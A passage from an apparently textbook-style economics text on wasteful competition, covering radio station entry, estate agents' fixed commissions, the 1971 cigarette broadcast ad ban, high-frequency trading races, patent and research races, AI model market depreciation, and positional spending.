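Both figures leave out the benefit to listeners, who pay nothing, so there is no price to show what a programme is worth to them. Berry and Waldfogel calculated how large that benefit would have to be to justify the actual number of stations. Advertisers were paying about 4.5 cents for an hour of one person's listening. If additional programming were worth roughly three times as much to listeners, or about 14 cents an hour, there would be no excess of stations. That is a small amount for an hour's entertainment, so the finding of too many stations depends heavily on a value that nobody has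 observed.

The 1999 model also treats all stations as equally different from one another. *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets* (Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, 2015) uses 2001 data to separate stations by format, such as rock, and in two popular formats also by quality. Suppose a city has three rock stations. Each must earn enough to cover its costs, so its revenue is an upper limit on the cost of running one. A fourth would not have covered its costs, so the revenue it could have expected is a lower limit on that cost.

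Using these limits, they found that the best arrangement for stations and advertisers would have 50 to 60 percent fewer stations in most formats, so the actual number was about twice the best number. When they applied the 1999 model to the same data, they got a figure of about four times, so ignoring the differences between stations had exaggerated the problem. They also estimated the money value of listening in several ways and concluded that there were probably still too many stations. But those estimates rest on assumptions about listeners and can't replace a price that listeners pay.

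A market with fewer competitors can offer more variety. The United States relaxed its limits on local radio ownership in 1996, and many stations merged. In *Mergers, Station Entry, and Programming Variety in Radio Broadcasting*, Berry and Waldfogel compared 243 markets in 1993 and 1997 and found that concentrated ownership reduced entry but increased the variety of programmes. Stations with the same owner also tended to have similar formats, possibly to leave no gap for a newcomer.

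### Estate agents and the fixed commission

American estate agents have long charged around 6 percent of a home's price, usually split between the seller's agent and the buyer's agent. If home prices double, the commission on each sale doubles too, even though selling a house may take no more work. Becoming an agent is easy. In 2007, Massachusetts required only 24 hours of classes and an exam for a salesperson's licence.

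These conditions resemble those in the cartel example. Suppose a city's agents sell 1,000 homes a year at $100,000 each for a 6% commission, and people will work as agents for $40,000 a year. Commissions total $6 million, which is enough to support 150 agents. If the price of a home rises to $200,000, commissions total $12 million and support 300 agents. The agents still sell 1,000 homes in all, so each sells 3.3 a year instead of 6.7. The 150 new agents could have earned $6 million in other jobs, so the waste equals the entire increase in commissions.

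Autor, in *Applied Competitive Analysis*, explains why homeowners gain so little from new agents. More agents would normally lower the price, but a fixed commission prevents that, so the new agents' income comes from existing agents. Autor allows that agents may work harder for clients when they have more rivals. If attracting more agents requires higher pay, existing agents keep some of the increase in commissions, so the waste is less than the full increase.

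Hsieh (2005), in *The Tragedy of the Commission*, gives a real comparison very close to the invented one. In 1980, homes cost about $100,000 in both Boston and Minneapolis, and agents sold an average of 6 a year in Boston and 7 in Minneapolis. By 1990, Boston's homes cost $200,000, and its agents sold 3.3 a year. Minneapolis homes still cost $100,000, and its agents sold 6.6. At a 6 percent commission, that came to $39,600 per agent in both cities. Boston's high prices had attracted more agents without making them richer.

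The same pattern appears in a sample much larger than two cities. In *Can Free Entry be Inefficient?*, Hsieh and Moretti (2002) found that where land prices rose, a larger share of workers became real estate agents, agents sold fewer homes per hour of work, and their real wages stayed the same. In a summary covering 282 metropolitan areas, Hsieh estimates that $8.2 billion of the $16 billion that agents earned in 1990 was waste. That estimate uses Athens, Georgia, as the benchmark, so it would be less reliable if Athens were an unusual market.

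According to Hsieh, the extra agents spend more of their time looking for clients, through cold calls, door-to-door visits, notepads with their picture on them and free pumpkins. They are competing for a fixed number of sales, and a free pumpkin doesn't help anyone find a house, though the homeowner may like it.

#### Could the service be better?

Agents in expensive cities might sell fewer homes because they do more for each client. If so, some of the apparent waste is better service. Hsieh and Moretti acknowledge that they can't completely rule this out. They tried to reduce the problem by comparing the same cities over time and using only the price differences that came from land, since a larger or more complicated house could need more work. They found buyers spent only slightly longer searching when prices rose, while homes sold faster. The faster sales suggest that agents had less work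 for each home, but a seller might also consider a quick sale good service.

Barwick and Pathak (2015), in *The costs of free entry*, looked for such benefits directly. They followed 10,088 agents in the towns around Boston from 1998 to 2007, using records of almost 258,000 listings. The number of active agents rose from about 3,800 to a peak of nearly 5,800 in 2005. In towns where agents faced more competition, homes were no more likely to sell and did not sell any faster. Homes listed by agents with one year of experience were 13 percent less likely to sell than those listed by agents with nine years or more.

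These measures don't cover everything a client might value, such as patient advice or quick replies. But if better service were the main reason for having so many agents, we would expect some of it to appear in how often and how quickly homes sell.

Barwick and Pathak then used agents' decisions to join and leave the profession to estimate what the work cost them, including the income they could have earned elsewhere. Their preferred estimate is about 80 percent of an agent's revenue. With this model, they simulated cutting the commission in half:

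- There would be 40 percent fewer agents.
- The average agent would sell 73 percent more homes.
- The saving in resources would be worth 23 percent of all commissions.

Commissions in the sample totalled $4.15 billion, so the resource saving would be about $950 million over the ten years. Barwick and Pathak reported in an earlier version of their paper that households would gain about $2 billion from the same cut. Roughly half of that gain would therefore come from eliminating waste, and the rest would be a transfer from agents.

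No such cut took place, so the simulation's accuracy depends on its model of how agents choose their careers. It may also miss some of the waste, because Barwick and Pathak dropped everyone who averaged fewer than 1.5 listings and purchases a year. They did this to exclude people who were only trading their own homes, but some of those dropped were probably agents who spent a lot of time looking for clients and found hardly any.

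The National Association of Realtors' *Competition and Real Estate Workshop Comment*, a letter to American regulators after a 2005 workshop, describes the industry as "extremely competitive". The number of agents and the time they spend chasing clients support that description. But competition for clients lowers the cost of selling a home only if agents also compete on price, and when they don't, more intense competition can mean more waste.

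#### The buyer's agent

*Real Estate Commissions and Homebuying* (Grochulski and Wang, 2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, estimates the cost of the half of the commission that goes to the buyer's agent. In the United States, the seller has usually paid this half. Sellers offered the buyer's agent exactly 3 percent on 96.5 percent of 2.58 million homes listed in the Houston area between 1997 and 2019.

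They assume that an agent spends 2.5 hours on each viewing and 40 hours on completing a purchase, at $41 an hour. Serving a typical buyer then costs about $2,500. The average home sold in 2019 cost about $351,000, so a 3 percent commission was roughly $10,500. Besides paying too much, buyers visit too many homes, because the agent doesn't charge for viewings. If agents charged enough for each viewing to cover its cost, the average search for a mid-priced home would fall from 10 weeks to 8.3.

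Grochulski and Wang calculate that charging buyers what the service costs would make consumers $38.52 billion a year better off, but only $480 million of this comes from more efficient searches. The other $38.04 billion is what agents now receive above the cost of serving buyers. Grochulski and Wang treat it as an upper limit on the waste, because it is wasted only to the extent that people spend time and money competing for it.

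They think the true figure is close to the limit. If agents were as productive as in the 1990s, there would be nearly a million fewer of them. If half of these work for buyers, the $38.04 billion comes to about $76,000 each, close to a salesperson's pay in other industries. The United States also has 26 times as many agents as the United Kingdom but only six times as many home sales. However, an agent who works part-time, or who would otherwise have stayed at home, gives up less than a full salary. The saving would be smaller if many agents are like this, or if a purchase usually takes much longer than 40 hours.

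### Advertising in a market that does not grow

Established firms can take customers from one another even when no new firm enters the market. Suppose an advertisement costs 300 and brings a firm 50 customers, each of whom adds 10 to its profit. The firm gains 200 after paying for the advertisement. But if 45 of those customers came from a rival that made the same profit on each, the rival loses 450, and the two firms together are 250 worse off. The advertisement is still worthwhile overall if it benefits the 50 customers by at least 250, or 5 each, perhaps by telling them about a product that suits them better. It probably doesn't benefit them that much if the two products are nearly identical.

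The rival has the same reason to advertise and may win its 45 customers back. If the advertisements don't bring new customers into the market, the two firms are in the same position as the rivals in the 100-unit game, and both would gain from a law that banned the advertisements.

#### The 1971 cigarette ban

Such a law took cigarette commercials off American television and radio on 2 January 1971. Congress passed it because of concern about smoking, but it also shows what can happen when all the firms in an industry lose an important way of competing at the same time.

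Cigarette advertising spending dropped sharply after the 1971 ban. According to *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, it then recovered and passed its old level within five years. The study fits a model of competing cigarette companies to the data and attributes 74 percent of the recovery to industry dynamics, meaning how the firms' positions and decisions developed over time, and 26 percent to learning, presumably about how to use the media still open to them. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) reports that companies moved their money into print, so the ban ended only part of their advertising competition.

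Cigarette sales did not fall after the ban on broadcast commercials. Manufacturers reported selling 534 billion cigarettes in 1970 and 547 billion in 1971, and sales rose every year until 1981. This is weak evidence that the commercials had only moved smokers between brands, because either of two other changes could have hidden a fall in demand. The population was growing, and the ban also removed most of the anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been required to run alongside cigarette commercials.

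The 1999 study estimates supply and demand together to separate business stealing from market growth. It finds that advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after the 1971 ban, but that it had made the industry more competitive before the ban. That is what we would expect if companies were mostly fighting over existing smokers. But a statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that the effect was zero, and other evidence suggests that it wasn't. *Tobacco Advertising*, which includes international evidence, estimates that banning nearly all forms of tobacco advertising reduces consumption by about 6 percent, while a limited ban does little or nothing. Companies can respond to a limited ban by advertising elsewhere, so stable sales after 1971 don't show that advertising as a whole failed to attract smokers.

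The effect on profits is less clear. A 1979 article in *Regulation*, a magazine now published by the Cato Institute, argued that the ban was in the industry's interest. The companies' average yearly advertising spending had risen by more than $60 million, or 50 percent, between 1956–63 and 1964–71, as they competed for shares of what the article calls a shrinking market. A ban would save them that expense and end the anti-smoking messages.

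Spending recovered, so any saving on advertising was temporary. Bihari and Seldon (2006) also estimate that the ban reduced cigarette companies' market power, meaning their ability to charge more than the product costs to make. This fits *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986), which finds that smokers paid more attention to price after the ban. Companies may have saved money on commercials for a few years but found it harder to keep prices high, and these studies don't show which effect was larger.

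Cigarette companies still spend heavily to compete for customers. The largest US manufacturers spent $8.06 billion on advertising and promotion in 2021, according to the Federal Trade Commission. But much less of the industry's marketing money now goes to advertisements, whose share fell from 82 percent in 1970 to 17 percent in 1991. The rest goes to promotions such as coupons. Because a coupon is largely a price cut that transfers money to the smoker, a dollar of marketing probably uses up fewer resources now than it did in 1970.

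#### What advertisements tell people

An advertisement can be useful even if it doesn't increase total sales. If drivers have never heard of Tom's shop, they can't go there, however close or cheap it is, and Fred has less reason to lower his prices. The 1986 study found that smokers became more likely to keep buying the same brand after the broadcast ban. They may have been happy with their brands, but companies had also lost an effective way to introduce new ones. Limiting advertising can therefore protect firms that are already well known.

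*The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (*Regulation*, 1986) makes a similar case for cigarette advertisements about health. It argues that smaller companies used them to win customers from larger ones, and that this competition led to rapid improvements in cigarette design after medical experts had called for changes. It also argues that regulators stopped a useful process when they restricted health claims.

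That argument depends on the claims being true. Smokers couldn't judge whether a new design was safer, and a company could win customers by suggesting that it was. In 2009, the United States banned descriptions such as "light" on the grounds that they were misleading. An advertisement that gives a price or an address is easier to check, so the customers it takes from a rival are more likely to end up better off.

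## When is a race to be first worth its cost?

An advertisement can tell drivers about a repair shop they would never have found. Other news would soon reach everyone anyway, so a trader benefits only from knowing it early. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed that such a head start can earn one person a fortune without benefiting the community as a whole.

### Next year's corn

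In Hirshleifer's example, everyone has 100 units of corn today. Next year everyone will have 200 if the weather is good and 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims to next year's corn. A claim to one unit delivered only in a good year trades for 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim to one unit delivered only in a bad year trades for 0.5.

Suppose one farmer learns for certain that the weather will be good. The farmer sells claims to 80 units of corn that pay out only in a bad year, and gets 40 units of today's corn for them because the other farmers don't know the claims are worthless. With those 40 units, the farmer buys claims to 133 units that pay out only in a good year. The farmer then has 333 units next year instead of 200. The harvest is no bigger, so the other farmers have 133 fewer between them.

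If everyone hears the forecast before trading starts, the price of good-year claims jumps to 0.5 and bad-year claims become worthless. Nobody can profit, and everyone ends up with the same corn as before. The community should therefore pay nothing for the forecast, although each farmer would pay a lot to be the only one who has it.

A forecast does benefit the community if it changes what people produce. Hirshleifer lets each farmer invest 1 unit of today's corn to get 2.5 extra units in either a good year or a bad year, but not both. At the original prices everyone prepares for a bad year, because 2.5 bad-year units sell for 1.25 units of today's corn and 2.5 good-year units sell for 0.75. A public forecast of good weather would make everyone switch, and each would have 2.5 more units next year. A farmer who keeps the forecast secret gains 137.5 units by trading on it but still prepares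 for a bad year, because bad-year corn sells for more.

The secret may not last, because once someone has bought good-year claims, they profit when the news gets out and the claims rise in price. Publishing the forecast then helps other people invest better if it comes early enough, such as a month before planting rather than a second before the official announcement.

Disagreement can increase the waste. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run, though knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner who expects to win $90 by betting wouldn't pay for the whole race. But several owners, each sure that their own horse will win, would share the cost.

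### The race for a stale quote

High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell securities within tiny fractions of a second, is the best-measured race to act first. Some trading firms constantly offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. They provide liquidity, so others can trade whenever they like without waiting for a partner.

Suppose one of these firms is offering 1,000 shares at £10.00 when a related price jumps in Chicago, making each share worth £10.02. The offer is now a "stale quote", and anyone who accepts it before the firm cancels it makes £20. The firm sends a cancellation and four rivals send orders to buy. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so only the first of the five to arrive succeeds.

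If all five firms buy faster equipment, one of them still arrives first and the prize is still £20. If they are equally fast, the firm that made the offer loses the race four times out of five. To cover these losses, it must widen the gap between its buying and selling prices, and ordinary investors pay for that gap whenever they trade.

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim studied price gaps between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index of American shares. A typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. Competition had raised the speed a firm needed to win without reducing the prize. They estimated that prize at about $75 million a year for this one trade.

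The equipment is expensive. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) mentions a privately built $300 million cable from 2010 that cut the round trip between Chicago and the New York area by about three milliseconds. Microwave links soon overtook it. Firms also rent space next to the exchanges' computers, put antennas on nearby rooftops and hire highly skilled engineers.

Unlike Hirshleifer's farmer, these traders can all see the same news at practically the same moment. Budish and colleagues blame the design of the exchange, which treats time as continuous and handles orders one by one. Even if every firm learned the news simultaneously and reacted equally fast, the exchange would still have to handle one order first, and its sender would get the profit.

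### Forty-three days in London

Ordinary market data leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they don't show these races. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used a record that includes the failures, with about 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

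| Races in the shares of Britain's largest companies | |
|---|---|
| Races per share in the FTSE 100 index | 537 a day, or about one a minute |
| Most common lead of the winner over the first loser | 5–10 millionths of a second |
| Part of FTSE 100 trading volume that took place in races | 22% |
| Average prize | About £2 |
| Races won by the six most active firms | 82% |

Firms were competing over such short times that in about 4 percent of races, the firm whose message arrived second won because of small random delays inside the exchange. Winning was also not always profitable, since in about a fifth of races the price had moved against the winner one second later.

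The profits from races equalled about 0.005 percent of the value of all other trading. At that rate, races cost someone who trades £10,000 of shares about 50 pence, and a pension fund that trades £1 billion about £50,000. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would reduce investors' cost of liquidity by 17 percent.

"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" estimates that the total at stake in races to trade first is about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. The worldwide estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how a race is defined. It assumes that other markets resemble London during nine weeks of 2015, and it leaves out currencies, government bonds and futures.

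The firms may spend less than $5 billion a year on winning these races. Six firms won most of the races in London, which suggests some of the money remains as profit. Some of their spending goes on fees for fast connections, which are partly a transfer to the exchanges.

### Slowing the market down

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, then carry out all the trades at a single price. In the example, the four rivals' orders would arrive in the same batch, so being first wouldn't help. They would have to outbid one another, pushing the price towards £10.02, and the firm with the stale quote would receive that price instead of £10.00.

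That firm would usually have time to cancel anyway. Suppose the fastest traders are 100 millionths of a second ahead of it. With an auction every tenth of a second, their lead matters only if the news arrives in the last 100 millionths of a second before an auction, which happens 0.1 percent of the time. Investors would wait a twentieth of a second on average, which few of them would notice.

A smaller change is a speed bump, a delay that the exchange deliberately adds to messages. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second. A delay that applies equally to everyone doesn't change which firm wins a race for an ordinary quote. IEX's delay mainly protects a special type of order, whose price the exchange updates while other messages are delayed.

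An exchange protects stale quotes better if it delays orders to trade but not cancellations. The exchange operator Cboe proposed such a delay, but the American securities regulator rejected it in 2020. This kind of delay also lets a firm withdraw its offer while an ordinary investor's order is on the way, so displayed prices may be less reliable than they look.

Aquilina and colleagues found no broad agreement among regulators about what to do. They calculated the 17 percent saving from a market with continuous trading, so it doesn't show what would happen if an exchange switched to auctions. The firms that win the races also have a strong financial reason to oppose a change.

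### Do fast traders help investors?

Defenders of high-frequency trading say it makes markets more liquid. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) summarizes one version of this argument, from Jovanovic and Menkveld. A firm that can change its quotes quickly is less likely to trade at an outdated price, so it can offer better prices. Somebody who wants to sell now can then trade with the firm, which sells the shares to a buyer who arrives later.

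Trading became much cheaper when computers replaced people on exchange floors, but Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in costs had happened by the mid-2000s, when traders still measured the race in milliseconds. We can therefore infer little from it about the value of saving the last few millionths of a second.

Of the quotes taken in races in London, the six most active firms took about 80 percent but had posted only 42 percent. Their speed helped them take other firms' stale quotes more than it helped them protect their own.

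We can test this race by imagining that everyone cuts their effort in the same proportion. If every fast trading firm became ten times slower, mostly the same firms would win, and prices would react a tiny fraction of a second later. That delay wouldn't change which factories companies build. Returning to human traders would do far more harm, so objecting to the race for speed doesn't mean objecting to computerized trading.

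### When two laboratories want the same patent

Hirshleifer distinguishes foreknowledge, such as a weather forecast, from discovery, which is learning something that nature would not reveal by itself. If only one laboratory is looking for a new medicine, it may be responsible for the whole public benefit. If another is close behind, the winner only makes the medicine available sooner, by the length of its lead. Suppose the medicine is worth 10 a year to patients, the patent is worth 60 to its owner, and the second laboratory would have succeeded a year later. The first laboratory then collects 60 for winning, although its win is worth only 10 to patients.

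In the patent-race models that economists developed around 1980, a discovery can come at any moment, and a laboratory's past spending doesn't change its present chance. Suppose n laboratories each pay K to enter, and each makes the discovery at a rate of h a year. The discovery is worth B to society when it arrives, the winner receives V of that, and the interest rate is r. In today's money, the expected net gains are

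society: B · nh/(nh + r) − nK

each laboratory: V · h/(nh + r) − K

The table uses a discovery worth 300 to society, an entry cost of 10, an annual discovery rate of 10 percent per laboratory, and an interest rate of 5 percent.

| Laboratories | Average wait | Society's net gain | Each nets if the winner gets 100 | Each nets if the winner gets 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 190 | 56.7 | 3.3 |
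| 2 | 5 years | 220 | 30.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 3.3 years | 227 | 18.6 | −4.3 |
| 9 | 1.1 years | 194 | 0.5 | −7.9 |

Three laboratories are best for society. A fourth would bring the discovery forward by an average of ten months, but this would be worth slightly less than its entry cost of 10. If the winner gets 100, a third of the discovery's value, nine laboratories enter. The excess entry comes from business stealing, as in Mankiw and Whinston's result. If the winner gets 20, only one laboratory enters.

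Whether a discovery attracts too much research or too little depends on how much of its value the winner receives, as in Guerra and colleagues' model. The patent-race model assumes that the laboratories learn nothing from each other and that each one's chance of success stays the same however long it has worked. But if one laboratory is visibly ahead, the others may give up, as the trailing side does in a best-of-three contest. If the losers discover something else along the way, nine laboratories are less wasteful than they appear.

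An inventor can also profit outside the patent system. Eli Whitney patented his cotton gin, a machine for cleaning cotton, in 1794, then spent years trying to enforce the patent with little success. Hirshleifer points out that Whitney was the first to know that the machine would change the price of cotton and the value of land suited to growing it. Whitney could have traded on that knowledge. An inventor who could both collect an invention's full value through a patent and speculate on its effects would receive too large a reward.

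In practice, few inventors have enough money to speculate on a large scale, and many other events can move the price of cotton. Hirshleifer concluded that we can't determine from theory alone whether inventors receive too much or too little.

### Do companies do too much research?

A firm's research can help other firms, which learn from it, or hurt them by taking their customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects. They used patents to measure how similar firms' technology was, and sales in different industries to measure how closely the firms competed. For example, a camera company and a maker of medical scanners may both work on image sensors but have no customers in common. If the camera company's research makes the scanner company more productive, the cause is shared knowledge.

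A boom in one technology could make all the firms in it spend more on research and become more productive at the same time. To separate this effect from the effect of the research itself, one study used changes in research spending caused by federal and state tax incentives. It found that the benefit from shared knowledge was much larger than the harm from lost customers, and that the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for the research.

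Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the data to 2015 and increased the number of American firms from 705 to 1,985. They estimated a social return of 58 percent and a private return of 14 percent. Roughly, another $100 of research adds $58 a year to the economy's output, and the firm that pays for the research gets $14 of that. They note that if the effect on rivals had dominated, there could have been too much research, as in an arms race.

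Other methods also suggest that there is too little research overall, but they disagree about how much. Adhami, an economist at Stanford, used the rate at which firms of different ages close to infer how quickly new products displace old ones. He estimated a gap of 16 percentage points between the social and private returns, while Lucking and colleagues estimated 44. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2026) found high returns to government-funded research outside defence, and report that these broadly agree with existing estimates for private research.

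There can be too little research on average and still too much in particular places. Lehr finds that some firms spend too much on research for the inventions they produce while others spend too little, and that this mismatch can explain 32 percent of the slowdown in productivity growth. Bloom and colleagues found lower social returns to research at smaller firms, which tend to work in technological niches where fewer others can use what they learn.

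The estimates for American firms cover publicly traded companies that had applied for patents, so they may not apply to a new company with one idea. They also measure the value of a little more research by a typical firm. If ten laboratories are already working on the same molecule, an eleventh could add almost nothing, even when the average return is 58 percent.

### Haste in structural biology

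Academic scientists compete for priority, the credit for publishing a discovery first. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured how much the losers miss out on in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Projects that came second were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top journal, and their papers received 21 percent fewer citations (Kellogg Insight, 2025). The race is therefore far from winner-take-all. If the winner's paper gets 100 citations, the loser's gets 79, so the winner gets about 56 percent of the total.

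Even so, scientists seem to hurry. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that gives each structure objective quality scores, such as how fine a detail the experiment could detect. They used what researchers could have known before starting to predict how many citations each structure would attract, then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

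The promising projects were 60 percent more likely to involve a race. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, but their quality was lower by about 0.7 standard deviations. (If quality scores follow a bell curve, that is like falling from the middle of the ranking to about the 24th percentile.)

Important proteins may be harder to study, but that doesn't seem to fully explain why their structures are of lower quality. When Hill and Stein tried to measure difficulty directly and account for it, their results hardly changed. They then looked at structural-genomics groups, which receive federal money to study a wide range of proteins and care less about publishing first. Only about 20 percent of these groups' structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of other scientists' structures. Quality fell more steeply with importance among the scientists who were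 competing, whereas it should have fallen equally steeply in both groups if difficulty were the whole explanation.

They also ran a survey experiment in several fields of science, varying how competitive a project appeared. Scientists who thought a project was more competitive planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks. A survey can't show what scientists would do in the laboratory, but the answers fit the pattern in the archive.

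Later teams usually recover most of the lost quality, but they normally have to run a completely new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving rushed structures, enough for 19,000 to 55,000 experiments at that price.

These figures leave out the benefits of competition. A rough structure that arrives two months early may help someone design a drug, and the chance of being first may persuade a scientist to take on the project. But if careful work would have delayed an important structure by only two months, the early version has to be very useful to justify paying for the experiment twice.

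The same pressure could affect inventions. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, some scholars worry that because patent law rewards the first person to file, inventors may rush to the patent office instead of improving what they have made.

### AI models that lose their customers in weeks

A trained AI model doesn't wear out, but its sales can collapse when rivals release better ones. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured this on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers buy access to models from many AI companies and can easily switch between them. They tracked individual model versions weekly from February 2024 to October 2026.

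The main results concern frontier versions, which were among the most capable tenth available at release. After a four-week launch period, the median frontier version lost half of its share of the marketplace's revenue in 12 weeks and about 96 percent in a year. Rival companies' newer versions took about four-fifths of the lost share, and the same company's newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers switch between versions from the same company.

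A falling share of a growing market doesn't always mean falling sales. Marketplace revenue rose about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less than it had after its launch period.

Zhang and colleagues infer that companies invest too little in improving their models, even though the companies are taking customers from one another. They compare the profit that a company's improvement takes from rivals with the benefit to users who get a better model without paying more. A company ignores both effects when it decides how much to invest.

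Suppose three AI companies each have 27 percent of the market, and the other 19 percent goes to an outside option that earns nobody a profit, such as free and openly available models. One company improves its model and attracts 100 new customers, each of whom brings a profit of 1. If customers switch from the alternatives in proportion to their market shares, 74 come from the two rivals, which together lose 74 in profit, and 26 come from the outside option.

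We can value the users' benefit by comparing the improvement with a price cut that would attract the same 100 customers. If a company has already chosen its most profitable price, a small cut doesn't change its profit. The 100 it would earn from the new customers must therefore equal what it would lose by charging its existing customers less. An improvement that attracts as many customers is worth the same to existing customers, so they gain 100, which is more than the 74 that the rivals lose.

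If s is one company's market share and s₀ is the share of the outside option, the general formula is

profit taken from rivals / unpaid benefit to users = (1 − s₀ − s)/(1 − s)

With s = 0.27 and s₀ = 0.19, the ratio is 0.74. This formula can never give a ratio above 1, which would mean too much investment, and it gives one below 1 whenever anybody uses the outside option. The shortfall therefore follows from the assumptions about how customers switch and how companies set prices, and the data affect only its size.

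Zhang and colleagues assume that each company sets the most profitable launch price, taking its rivals' prices as given ("static pricing"). They also tried profit margins between 40 and 80 percent with several estimates of how strongly customers react to price, and got ratios from 0.15 to 0.89. A ratio above 1 would require a stronger reaction than any of their estimates. However, they had no experiment with random price changes, so they can't be sure how customers react.

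The comparison also holds rivals' strategies fixed, so it leaves out any extra spending that one company's improvement provokes from the others. That response makes an arms race escalate in Richardson's equations. Zhang and colleagues tested how much it matters with a simulated game in which companies choose when to release new versions. Even there, companies released less often than would be best for companies and users together. But they could solve the game only for some release costs, so the result may not hold for the rest.

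Customers on OpenRouter are unusually willing to switch models. Rivals would probably win over large businesses with long contracts more slowly. The calculation also counts only the companies' profits, the users' benefits and the cost of computing, so it leaves out any harm a hurried release does to people who are neither sellers nor customers.

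## What happens when people spend to outrank one another?

The value of many purchases depends on what other people have, just as credit for a discovery depends on who finishes first. Such purchases, called positional goods, include large houses, impressive cars and smart interview suits.

Fred Hirsch illustrated the problem with a crowd. *Progress on Tiptoe* (The Harvard Crimson, 1977) gives a version in which a man at the circus stands on tiptoe to get a better view. Soon everyone is on tiptoe, and nobody sees better than before. Anyone who came down alone would see less, so they all stay up.

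In *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (2004), the economist Robert Frank gives a similar example about job interviews. Some candidates buy expensive tailored suits, which makes the others less likely to impress the interviewer, so the others buy better suits too. Each candidate's chance of getting the job is back where it started, but they have all spent more. Frank uses the term "positional externality" for the harm that one person's purchase does to others by changing how they compare.

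People can't all raise their rank by spending more. If ten people are ranked from 1 to 10, the person in fifth place can move up to fourth only if somebody else drops. Hirsch therefore argued in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his 1976 book, that economic growth can't satisfy people's desire for distinction, exclusive access or leadership positions.

Hirsch also counted some things, such as suburban land and senior jobs, as positional because their supply is limited. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, objects that although only 500 people can run Fortune 500 companies, the number of companies isn't fixed, and neither is the number of good jobs in them. Competition for things in limited supply also differs from competition for rank in the resources it uses. If ten families bid for the only house on a lake, the price goes up, which transfers money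 to the seller. If ten families each try to build the largest house in town, they use up timber and labour.

### A model of display

Suppose everyone has an income of 1. Each person spends s on display, such as a showy car, and the remaining 1 − s on ordinary goods. A person's well-being is

ln(1 − s) + 2(s − average s)

The logarithm means that each extra unit of ordinary goods is worth less than the one before. The second part is the gain from displaying more than average, or the loss from displaying less. One more unit of display adds 2 and takes away 1/(1 − s), the value of the ordinary goods the person gives up. These are equal when s is 0.5. In a large group, one person's spending barely changes the average, so 0.5 is the best choice whatever the others do.

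| Well-being of one person | Everyone else spends 0 | Everyone else spends 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Spends 0** | 0 | −1.00 |
| **Spends 0.5** | 0.31 | −0.69 |

This is the 100-unit game again. Everyone spends half their income on display, nobody's relative position changes, and they all end up at −0.69 instead of 0.

The amount people spend on display depends on the weight given to rank, which is 2 in this example. At any weight w above 1, each person spends a share of income equal to 1 − 1/w, which is 20 percent at a weight of 1.25 and 75 percent at a weight of 4. At a weight of 1 or less, nobody spends anything on display.

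Growth doesn't help in this model. If everyone's income doubles to 2, each person spends 1.5 on display and still has 0.5 for ordinary goods. This fits Hirsch's pessimism, but it depends on the assumption that an extra unit of display is worth 2 however much a person already has. If the second part of the formula is instead ln(s/average s), people spend half their income on display at every income level, and their ordinary consumption doubles when their income does.

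#### What if everything is positional?

Most positional goods are also useful in themselves. A large house has room for guests even if the neighbours' house is larger. Suppose each family divides 100 between housing (h) and holidays (v), and its well-being is

ln h + ln v + p · ln(h/average h) + q · ln(v/average v)

Here p is how much people care about having better housing than others, and q is the same for holidays. The family spends a share (1 + p)/(2 + p + q) of its money on housing. If p and q are both zero, it spends 50 of its 100 on housing. If p is 1 and q is zero, it spends 67, and every family has less holiday than it would like, yet none has a better house than its neighbours. This hurts each family about as much as losing 5.7 of its 100 would. That is far less than the 17 it moved into housing, because the extra rooms are still useful.

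If p and q are both 1, families go back to spending 50 on each and waste nothing. Similarly, Frank (2005) argues in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* that rival nations would have no arms race if they cared as much about outranking each other in living standards as in weapons. So evidence of waste must show that people care about rank more for some goods than for others, not just that they care about rank.

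### Would people give up income for rank?

In 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. In one question, respondents chose between earning $50,000 while others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earn $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the $50,000. Respondents cared much less about rank when the question was about holidays.

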